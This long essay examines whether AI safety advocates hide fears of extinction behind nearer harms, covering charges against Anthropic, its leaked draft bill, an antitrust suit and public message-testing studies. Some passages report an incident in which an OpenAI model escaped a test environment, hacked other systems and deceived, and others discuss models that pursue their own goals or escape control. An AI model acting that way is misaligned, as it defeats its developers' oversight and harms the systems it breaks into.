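Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who also invests in AI start-ups, made the charge that October in his newsletter, The Batch. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he wrote that lobbyists for large companies, some of which would rather not compete with open models, were trying to persuade policymakers that AI was dangerous enough to require licenses. He thought others had incentives too, since individuals could earn speaking fees, nonprofits could raise money, and legislators could attract donations by acting tough. But he did not doubt that many people who feared extinction were sincere. His argument holds even if only a few lobbyists exploit other people's fear, which makes it more plausible than a theory in which everyone is pretending. Ng did not name any lobbyist or company, though. In a 2026 letter, he turned to the safety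 movement's message testing.

Critics on the left tend to allege that safety warnings distract from other harms as well as serving regulatory capture. Deborah Raji, who objected to licensing, also worried that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Kayser-Bril (2026) developed the complaint about distraction in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but he argues that AI companies do something new by talking up a hypothetical catastrophe. He says this makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful machines can manage them.

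Kayser-Bril points out that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. This is a fair point against Musk, who started his own AI company that year. Kayser-Bril's other evidence is a sequence of events. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits his theory, but it doesn't show that the warning caused the push to weaken the Act, and he has no document in which an executive proposes the strategy. He thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than met in secret to plan it.

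A company that warns of extinction as a diversion, to escape regulation, should be content with voluntary promises, but one that seeks capture needs an actual law to burden its rivals.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Clark published an essay based on a talk he had given in Berkeley. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and urged companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. Sacks, who was still at the White House, replied on X with the best-known version of the charge, though Clark had opposed licensing two years earlier. Pietsch (2025) reported on October 14, in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, that Sacks had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was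 hurting start-ups.

Sacks soon alleged another motive. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he said the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California. A company might want both to enrich itself and to spread its politics. But an accuser who moves this quickly from one hidden motive to another is probably confident that one exists without having much evidence of which it is.

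*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in" national rules through one state. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. 404 Media observed that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks that the warnings were self-serving, because they make the companies seem more powerful and valuable. But it found the argument less compelling from Sacks and Musk, who had influenced AI policy through the president.

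In his reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had not supported California's safety bill, SB 53, until it exempted all but the biggest developers.

The quarrel resumed in August 2026. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reported a claim that the investor Gavin Baker had made on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Baker said that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's claim is secondhand and shouldn't count for much. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, also repeated the charge of regulatory capture. He said an agency to approve models would be a "DMV for AI", with long queues that would help China.

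Amodei replied that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading firms and give smaller ones an advantage, usually by exempting firms below some level of revenue or training cost. Levine had described this mechanism three years earlier. Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for open models, but he doubted that such models did much to spread economic power, since running them still takes a lot of computing.

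Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow more rules than AI companies do under federal law. He conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation can leave plenty of competition, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model, so it is weak evidence about an industry that might have only five or six serious competitors even without regulation.

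### Which laws the companies supported

A company that warns about AI for commercial advantage should act differently from one whose leaders sincerely expect a catastrophe. The first should support rules that cost it little but would ruin its rivals, oppose exemptions for small firms, and lose interest when a rule threatens its own products. The second should want strict rules and accept them even when they hurt the company. Neither prediction is exact, because a company whose leaders fear a catastrophe still has investors, and it may settle for a weak law if it can't get a strong one.

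SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. Wiener then sponsored SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 at the expense of safety and liability provisions.

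According to Nolan, Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53. This is a problem for Sacks's theory. The law exempts the start-ups he said it would damage, but it covers Anthropic. Judging by Kahn's figures, Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $9 billion a year by the end of 2025, well above the threshold. And if the law protected the largest firms from competition, the other large firms should have wanted it too. Perhaps Anthropic saw an advantage over them because it was already publishing its protocols, but publishing a document is not much of a burden for Google. The law was so easy to obey, though, that supporting it isn't strong evidence of sincerity either.

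Anthropic also opposed the Trump administration's attempt to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and called for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. A company might take these positions out of sincere concern or out of self-interest. Export controls, for example, also hold back Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's political money is more informative. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reported that Wiener's campaign for Congress received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit with substantial funding from Anthropic. His opponents criticized this, and Wiener attributed the support to his record as the first American legislator to get an AI law passed. He wants a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and a kill switch, and he says of AI development, "We need to slow this down." A company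 that wanted only to burden small rivals could have supported a candidate whose policies suited it better.

Other money from the industry supports lighter regulation. *The Influence Machine* describes Leading the Future, a political committee that discloses its donors but also works through a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can spend unlimited amounts on issue advertising without naming its funders. A complaint about hidden funders applies at least as well to the campaign against safety rules.

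### The leaked Anthropic bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the companies and their models, and the companies could pay them as long as their pay didn't depend on the results.

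Safety advocates thought the draft was far too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic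 had supported, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim praised parts of the draft, including its provisions on security and on models that escape containment. But he thought it looked as if business interests had won out over safety, and like the work of a company trying to protect itself from an administration that had already targeted it.

The draft is bad evidence for Sacks's theory. A company that wanted regulation to ruin its small competitors would ask for expensive audits and a licensing agency, but Anthropic had asked for cheap audits and no licenses. The draft does suggest a different commercial motive, a powerful company's ordinary wish to avoid strict supervision. One could also call this regulatory capture, since the rules would suit the firm that drafted them, but small firms would not be the victims. The draft also fits poorly with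 the idea that Anthropic's leaders are doomsayers who will use any pretext to stop AI, because such people would be unlikely to make it so difficult to block a model.

Anthropic replied that little of this was secret. A spokesperson said the draft put into legal language a framework the company had been promoting to lawmakers since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the company had shared the text with a small number of offices at their request, that it left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas about slowing development were not ready to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody puts everything they want into a draft, but thought that a company circulating this one must be roughly content with it. Cimino also said the wording on state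 laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

The hidden-agenda charge usually concerns someone who sounds moderate in public but is more alarmed in private, whereas here the private proposal was milder than the public warnings. Anthropic seems to have lost trust after the leak mainly among people who shared its fears. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company long known for promoting safety as now on the defensive. On December 1, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his proposals on all frontier companies, and that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

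### The lawsuit over slowing down

A month before the leak, Anthropic had faced nearly the opposite accusation, that it was restraining AI too much. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate in slowing AI's advance. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

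The economic argument is that if four carmakers agreed to improve their cars more slowly, each could spend less on engineering without losing customers to the others. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

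But the companies would also need an agreement if they were sincere. Each might want to slow down but fear that the others would overtake it. In July, senior employees of several leading labs had signed a statement in which they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The proposal alone is therefore little help in distinguishing a cartel from a group of frightened competitors.

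Other details count a little more against the charge. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public, whereas cartels usually operate in secret. Amodei raised the antitrust problem himself and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the talks "or at least" enabled them. This is somewhat reassuring, although a cartel would also benefit from the government's permission. A slowdown among four companies would also give everyone else time to catch up, so it would be much more profitable for the four if the law restrained the others too. If the companies began to demand strict limits on challengers and loose ones on themselves, the commercial explanation would become much more convincing.

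The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, used the companies' own warning as a reason to trust them less. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

### Making both accusations at once

Many critics say that the safety movement is both fanatical and self-serving. In September 2026 Matthew Petti argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that people inside and outside the AI companies hold an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon replace humanity. He argued that their efforts to prevent a disaster would leave an unaccountable monopoly in control of the technology, and that banning uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding AI or defending itself against it.

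Petti's version is consistent because monopoly results from the belief but need not be its purpose. Sacks sometimes comes close to this view. In August he wrote that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". That is a real disagreement, and both sides may be sincere. The two accusations conflict only when a critic claims the fear is both fake and fanatical.

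From the other side, Williams complained on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that effective altruists are too close to AI companies to restrain them and too open to handing the future to AI. The next day, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the listing had created a group of billionaires and multimillionaires who were effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. If these Anthropic employees give to groups that evaluate or criticize AI companies, those groups will depend on the share price of a company they are supposed to judge.

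This worry applies even to an adviser who is sincere about the risk of extinction, because she may find it easier to believe that the company run by her friends is the responsible one. The furious reaction to Anthropic's draft bill suggests that these ties have not silenced the safety movement, although criticizing a company's bill is much easier than asking the company to stop building its product.

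The two suspicions imply opposite biases in the legislator's adviser. If Sacks is right, she will favor rules that Anthropic can afford and its competitors can't. If Williams is right, she will be lenient with Anthropic. The legislator could learn something about both by asking her which parts of the leaked bill she would change.

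## The case for leading with nearer and more familiar harms

The adviser could defend herself by telling the legislator that she meant what she said about bioweapons, that he could support the same bill without sharing her fear of extinction, and that he would have stopped listening if she had opened with that fear. She could add that the bill would require companies to test their models before release, which might catch both dangers.

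Many advocates would defend themselves in much the same way, and some have run experiments on which dangers get people to act. Those experiments are the best evidence for this defense, but critics now cite them as evidence of a hidden agenda.

### Different reasons for the same vote

In the summer of 2025 the Senate considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House had already passed. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the odd alliance that stopped it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator and former teacher, did not want Washington to undo a Texas law that protected children. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Labor leaders and left-wing Democrats opposed the ban, and so did Steve Bannon, whose colleague Joe Allen thinks it is blasphemous to build something greater than the human mind. The Senate voted 99 to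 1 to remove the ban.

None of these people had to believe that AI might wipe out humanity. If the alliance had required that belief, it would have been much smaller. Members of a coalition need reasons they can accept, but they don't need to share a motive, because a senator's vote against the ban counts the same whether the senator was thinking of chatbots or of extinction.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted to build on alliances of this kind. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it argued that campaigns against particular uses of AI, such as the one against facial recognition after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, were still "disparate and localized", whereas climate campaigners had turned scattered concerns into a global movement. By April 2026, IPPR, a British think tank, saw an anti-AI coalition forming from protests over extreme risks,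 copyright and children's safety.

People worried about nearer harms have also supported appeals about extinction. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and asked whether humanity should build minds that might replace it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose map of the safety movement David Sacks relied on, criticized the letter in Techdirt's *2023*, pointing out that many who signed did not think AI posed an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. If it was acceptable for them to sign a letter about extinction because they worried about misinformation or jobs, it is hard to see why someone who fears extinction shouldn't sign one about jobs.

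The weak point of the coalition argument is that motives help predict what an ally will want next. Paxton told Woolf that she wants Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state". She and someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI development could both oppose the ban, but they would disagree about almost any law that followed, so Paxton would be better off knowing her ally's motive even though she doesn't need to share it.

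### "This too" and "only this"

Advocates who lead with nearer harms can present them as one concern among several or as their only concern. Peyton Hornberger runs communications at the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants a cautious approach to the technology. She told Woolf that the movement had "two big buckets" of concerns, immediate harms and existential threats, and then talked mainly about children and chatbots. Anyone who joins the Alliance because of chatbots can learn from this interview that extinction is also among its concerns. The adviser, by contrast, talked for half an hour and mentioned only bioweapons, implying that there was no other concern.

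The difference matters most when someone exposes a group's motives. A newspaper can't reveal that Hornberger's group worries about existential threats, because she has already said so. She may lose some trust by mentioning extinction, but probably less than if she had opened with it, since her listeners have already heard something they agree with.

Speakers who mention only the nearer harms are not always misleading anyone. Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI, and then ran for Congress against heavy spending by the industry. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he said his opponents feared him as an obstacle to their control "over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment". Nobody expects a candidate to list every risk in a sound bite. But the legislator thought he was getting an expert's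 judgment of which dangers mattered, and he drew a false conclusion from what she left out.

### Dangers that people can picture

Part of the case is psychological. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people resist warnings of extinction for three reasons. They avoid reminders of their own death, and become defensive when they can't. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI seem unreal to them. And they engage most with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover.

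The paper contrasts this with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and told Congress that the company's chatbot had encouraged him. Google searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the international summit on AI safety that followed, but rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on the lawsuit.

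This example fits the third habit much better than the first. A teenager's suicide is a reminder of death, yet people did not turn away from it. Being able to imagine it happening in their own family seems to have mattered more than any reluctance to think about dying. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that nobody has directly tested whether these mechanisms apply to AI, and that search data are volatile.

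*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that supports the idea that concrete stories work better. In it, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than statistical ones did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. An advocate could apply this finding by talking about Adam Raine or by telling more vivid stories about extinction.

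An obvious objection is that millions of people campaigned against nuclear war, which could have ended civilization. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, with changing opinion and policy. They reply that viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many had lived through the bombing of other cities. If they are right, people can be moved by a catastrophe once they have seen a small version of it, so the case for avoiding the subject of AI catastrophe might not last if a smaller AI disaster happens.

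### What the message tests measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 short messages they had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

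Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk did worst. The abstract says existential risk came last "across all demographics", but it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The method also forces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if every message would have moved people. The test therefore can't show that talk of extinction has no effect or puts people off.

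The results support the adviser less than she might hope. Arguments about weapons of mass destruction, her own subject, did only modestly well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An advocate choosing arguments from this test would have dropped bioweapons and talked about jobs. The test also took place two years after the Senate hearing that frightened Mitt Romney, so it can't explain why anyone talked about bioweapons there.

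The paper names no funder. Two of its four authors worked for the Seismic Foundation, and the other two for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They were open about wanting to mobilize the public.

Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial, *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, was larger, and the lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The 14 is best read as relative to the top theme, not as the percentage of readers who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition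 for AI regulation.

The lab had asked for $52,750 for a project of this kind in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a pitch on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. The pitch promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately" and named nine recent funders, including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund but not Open Philanthropy. A reader might suspect that climate money influenced the lab's finding that environmental harms work best, although the advance registration makes this less likely.

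A better reason for caution is that a theme can make people more willing to act without changing what they do, as the same lab later found. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on about 3,500 British adults. All five improved attitudes and three made people more willing to act, but only one changed behavior, raising clicks on a real petition or a tool for contacting a member of Parliament by two percentage points.

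The two AI studies also differ on jobs, which ranked first in America but well behind environmental harms in Britain. The American test didn't include the environment, so jobs had less competition. In the American study's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw a reason for political action.

The most recent tests suggest that warnings about extinction may not always be received badly. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, went on to emerging ones, and then raised the possibility of AI threatening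 humans "all-by-itself". It finished by proposing regulations.

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. More details then emerged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had broken out of a closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Fortune (2026) reported that two models had escaped, and that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed the July letter about pacing development. In the second script, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this incident. It found that listeners who had never heard of the incident were horrified and stopped dismissing the larger risks as fearmongering.

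This is what we would expect from the comparison with Hiroshima, but it is weak evidence. The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds and left the sample size out of its summary, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the incident. The firm also didn't name a client in the summary, which is awkward because the document is about how to persuade people to support regulation.

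Another of the firm's findings may be more useful to the adviser. In the first round, people supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This makes coalitions easier to build, because people did not need to share her fear to want the rules. It also makes her silence about catastrophe harder to justify, because people supported the rules after hearing about it, even though many found it implausible.

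Kayser-Bril, who worries that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, suspects that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. The message tests found nearly the opposite among the public.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested for this distraction in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, and participants worried more about immediate harms throughout. Legislative committees have limited time, though, so extinction could still displace bias from their agendas even if public concern about bias doesn't fall.

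This evidence gives an advocate some reason to talk about jobs or children first. But none of these studies compared a message that left out extinction with one that mentioned it at the end. The adviser would need that comparison to show that she gained anything by leaving it out.

### Whether one law can deal with both

A campaign about jobs or children helps someone who fears extinction only if the resulting laws also make extinction less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues think outrage over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, each of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy.

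Britain offers a partial precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of harmful material on social media, helped build support for the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots, which few people were thinking about when the campaign for the act began.

But the overlap is only partial. Auditing how a chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers doesn't test whether it would deceive its developers or help someone make a pathogen. A law that creates auditors and gives them access to the models makes those other tests easier to add, but somebody still has to add them, and the parents who campaigned for the teenage safety audits may have stopped campaigning by then. The regulations that Engagious tested vary in the same way. Reporting serious incidents would help with almost any danger from AI. Giving residents more say over data centers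 might slow the industry a little, but it mostly addresses a different complaint.

### How the tests became evidence for the prosecution

Weiss-Blatt began writing about message testing in 2023, in two articles called "The AI Panic Campaign". According to a newsletter summary, Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she accused the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of testing stories on the public to see which best persuaded people that AI would cause extinction. The groups compared results by age, sex and politics. For example, "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. Weiss-Blatt thought the groups wanted to create a panic that would win support for a moratorium.

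Both groups described this work in public. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, Nik told Effective Altruism Forum readers that he was focusing on message testing that month. He wanted to write a handbook on "communicating existential risk from AI" and on calling for a moratorium, and he invited readers to contribute stories for testing. The campaign had $2,073.24 in its account and was running a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. Existential Risk Observatory published its results in *AI X-risk in the news*, for which participants rated their concern about existential risk from 0 to 10 before and after seeing media items on the subject.

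These tests are poor evidence of moderated framing. The groups wanted people to fear extinction, said so, and looked for the words that would frighten them most. In 2023, Weiss-Blatt objected to people promoting their greatest fear too skillfully, which is a complaint about manipulation.

In 2026 the complaint changed. Reletter's directory entry for Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, *AI PANIC*, lists an article in which she treats Social Change Lab's trial as a sign of "an important shift in AI doomers' messaging", after years in which warnings of extinction had failed to catch on. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher and investor, discussed the same study in his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) and credited her newsletter. He wrote that he respects the "intellectual honesty" of people who sincerely worry that AI may cause extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objected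 to organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI, and warned readers to expect a flood of messages about warfare and the environment.

Ng called AI-enabled warfare alarming and said harm to children deserves serious attention. But he thought one-sided campaigns about real problems produce bad laws. He gave the example of nuclear power, where he blames oil companies for spreading fears that kept a cleaner source of energy from growing.

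His letter states the hidden-agenda charge well, partly because he says what would satisfy him. It is also a little discouraging for anyone considering candor, because honest people who fear extinction would have earned his respect but still lost the argument. Immediately after praising them, he recalls that "doomsayers" used to push that argument and that "fortunately our community beat it back".

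### When testing becomes deception

The usual reply to the charge that testing messages proves bad faith is that every serious campaign does it. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a trial conducted with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and involving more than 350,000 Facebook users. Campaigners concerned with AI's effects on schools, housing and health can use the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit based on similar research.

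This is a fair answer to Weiss-Blatt's 2023 articles but a less complete one to Ng. Extinction Rebellion tested how to talk about the climate, which nobody doubts it cares about, whereas Social Change Lab's trial compared different subjects to talk about. An advocate who uses the trial to choose a subject may end up campaigning about something she had hardly thought about before seeing the scores.

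That still need not be deceptive. Suppose a campaigner fears extinction most but also worries about jobs. If she reads the American results and decides to talk about jobs, she is choosing what to emphasize. If she reads the British results and starts warning about the water data centers use, while privately thinking the amount is trivial, she is asserting something she doesn't believe. She might be tempted to do this because environmental harm got the highest score and, Ng argues, the public already overestimates the environmental damage from data centers. The campaigner would also be lying if a reporter asked what worried her most about AI and she said jobs.

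Invented evidence is another way to cross the line. One of the messages that Trippenbach and colleagues tested was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." As a line in a survey it is harmless. In an advertisement, with an actor's face beside it, it would be false testimony unless a real person had said it. (It did badly, so the temptation is small.)

Ng names no campaigner who did any of these things, but he suggests a reasonable way to look for one, by asking whether a group's position is consistent or changes with whatever might sway the public at the moment. A group that took up data centers the week after a message test and dropped them after the next one would not meet that standard of consistency.

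*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is a harder case because it is open about its motives. A footnote to readers in the AI safety community reads, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and the paper recommends that campaigns begin with jobs and children. The plan is not secret. But a parent who responds to an advertisement about chatbots will probably never read the footnote, or the passage that lists age restrictions on chatbots among the "shallow interventions" at which a campaign might stall. An age restriction might be all the parent wants, and someone who had spent a year fighting for one would have some reason to feel used on learning that the strategists considered stopping there a failure.

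## The case for stating extinction fears openly

The adviser's defense depends on a guess that the legislator would have stopped listening if she had opened with extinction. Some people who share her fear think advisers like her guess wrong and make things harder for everyone else trying to prevent a catastrophe.

Most of their case comes from three texts. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused much of the AI safety movement of hiding its wish to stop the development of advanced AI. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, made a similar complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Later that year, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning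 AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its online supplement includes a short answer by Soares, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

Leahy and Alfour count hiding a belief as lying whenever it predictably leaves other people believing something false. The most popular reply was that this misleads people but isn't lying, and that backing a second-best policy doesn't even mislead them. For example, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15, provided she doesn't deny wanting $20. In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour answered that he does count omissions as lies if they make people more wrong about the world or about the speaker.

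The adviser lied by his definition, though by the ordinary one she only withheld a stronger belief. The choice of word affects how much to blame her, but not whether speaking up would have achieved more. Leahy and Alfour think she should speak up even if, as far as she can tell, honesty makes a catastrophe more likely. Alfour concedes that lying in public "works", although in 2023 he and Leahy had called it "a terrible strategy". Both can be true if concealment helps the person who does it but hurts others who share her fear, which is roughly what they argue. Their other claims, and nearly all of Soares's, are about what persuades people and keeps their trust.

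### The speaker's embarrassment

Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If the adviser apologizes before she mentions extinction, the legislator will infer that the belief is slightly shameful. He is more likely to take it seriously if she talks about it as she would about any serious danger. So an adviser who once raised extinction hesitantly, got a cool reception and went back to talking about bioweapons may have learned only that the hesitant approach doesn't work. Soares suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that others will react badly.

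Soares's favorite example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to say what really worried them, but the strongest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself until it became superintelligent and wiped everyone out, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

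*A case for courage* also appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear extinction from AI, and Soares argued at length with readers there. Like the adviser's half hour, one of his examples of a sentence that lacks courage left out the speaker's main worry. The speaker says everybody can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, but thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger.

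Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that nobody should sound ashamed, but he disliked the advice to treat the danger as obvious. Listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may not feel free to ask why the speaker believes it. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He used "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, which people can do politely. Another reader pointed out that the advice also suits people with milder beliefs, who can say without apology that the risk is real and needs more attention.

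The dinner is weak evidence for this argument. The official already feared superintelligence, so the other guests didn't need to be cautious with him. But we can't infer from it how a confident manner would affect a legislator who had never thought about the subject, or who thought it was silly.

### Remedies for the wrong problem

Suppose the adviser persuades the legislator, and Congress requires AI companies to block questions about making pathogens. Each company puts a filter between its customers and its model, and a would-be terrorist who asks how to make a virus more contagious gets a refusal. If the filter works, it deals quite well with the danger she described. But it does nothing about a model that pursues its own goals, because such a model can act without being asked. The company can also keep training more powerful models, and might lose control of one before any customer uses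 it.

This is the policy-mismatch argument, that laws won by citing a lesser problem will be designed for that problem. The adviser's own bill, which requires tests before release, would do better than a filter, but even a good test would come too late if the danger begins while the company is using the model internally. Soares accepts that the problems overlap somewhat and that advocates can build support by pointing this out. But he thinks the world is very unlikely to arrive at an adequate response to superintelligence by accident while focused on something else.

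He and Yudkowsky say they have spent years watching acquaintances "shop around problems like ChatGPT-enabled bioterrorists", without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. That is probably true, but it is a demanding standard, and MIRI's years of blunt warnings hadn't met it either. Biden's 2023 executive order, which RAND staff helped to draft, did at least make developers report safety test results to the government. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, gives the complaint some support, saying that policymakers are "still worried about the wrong risks". Its author runs a think tank that tries to change policymakers' minds, and tells readers to discount the claim accordingly.

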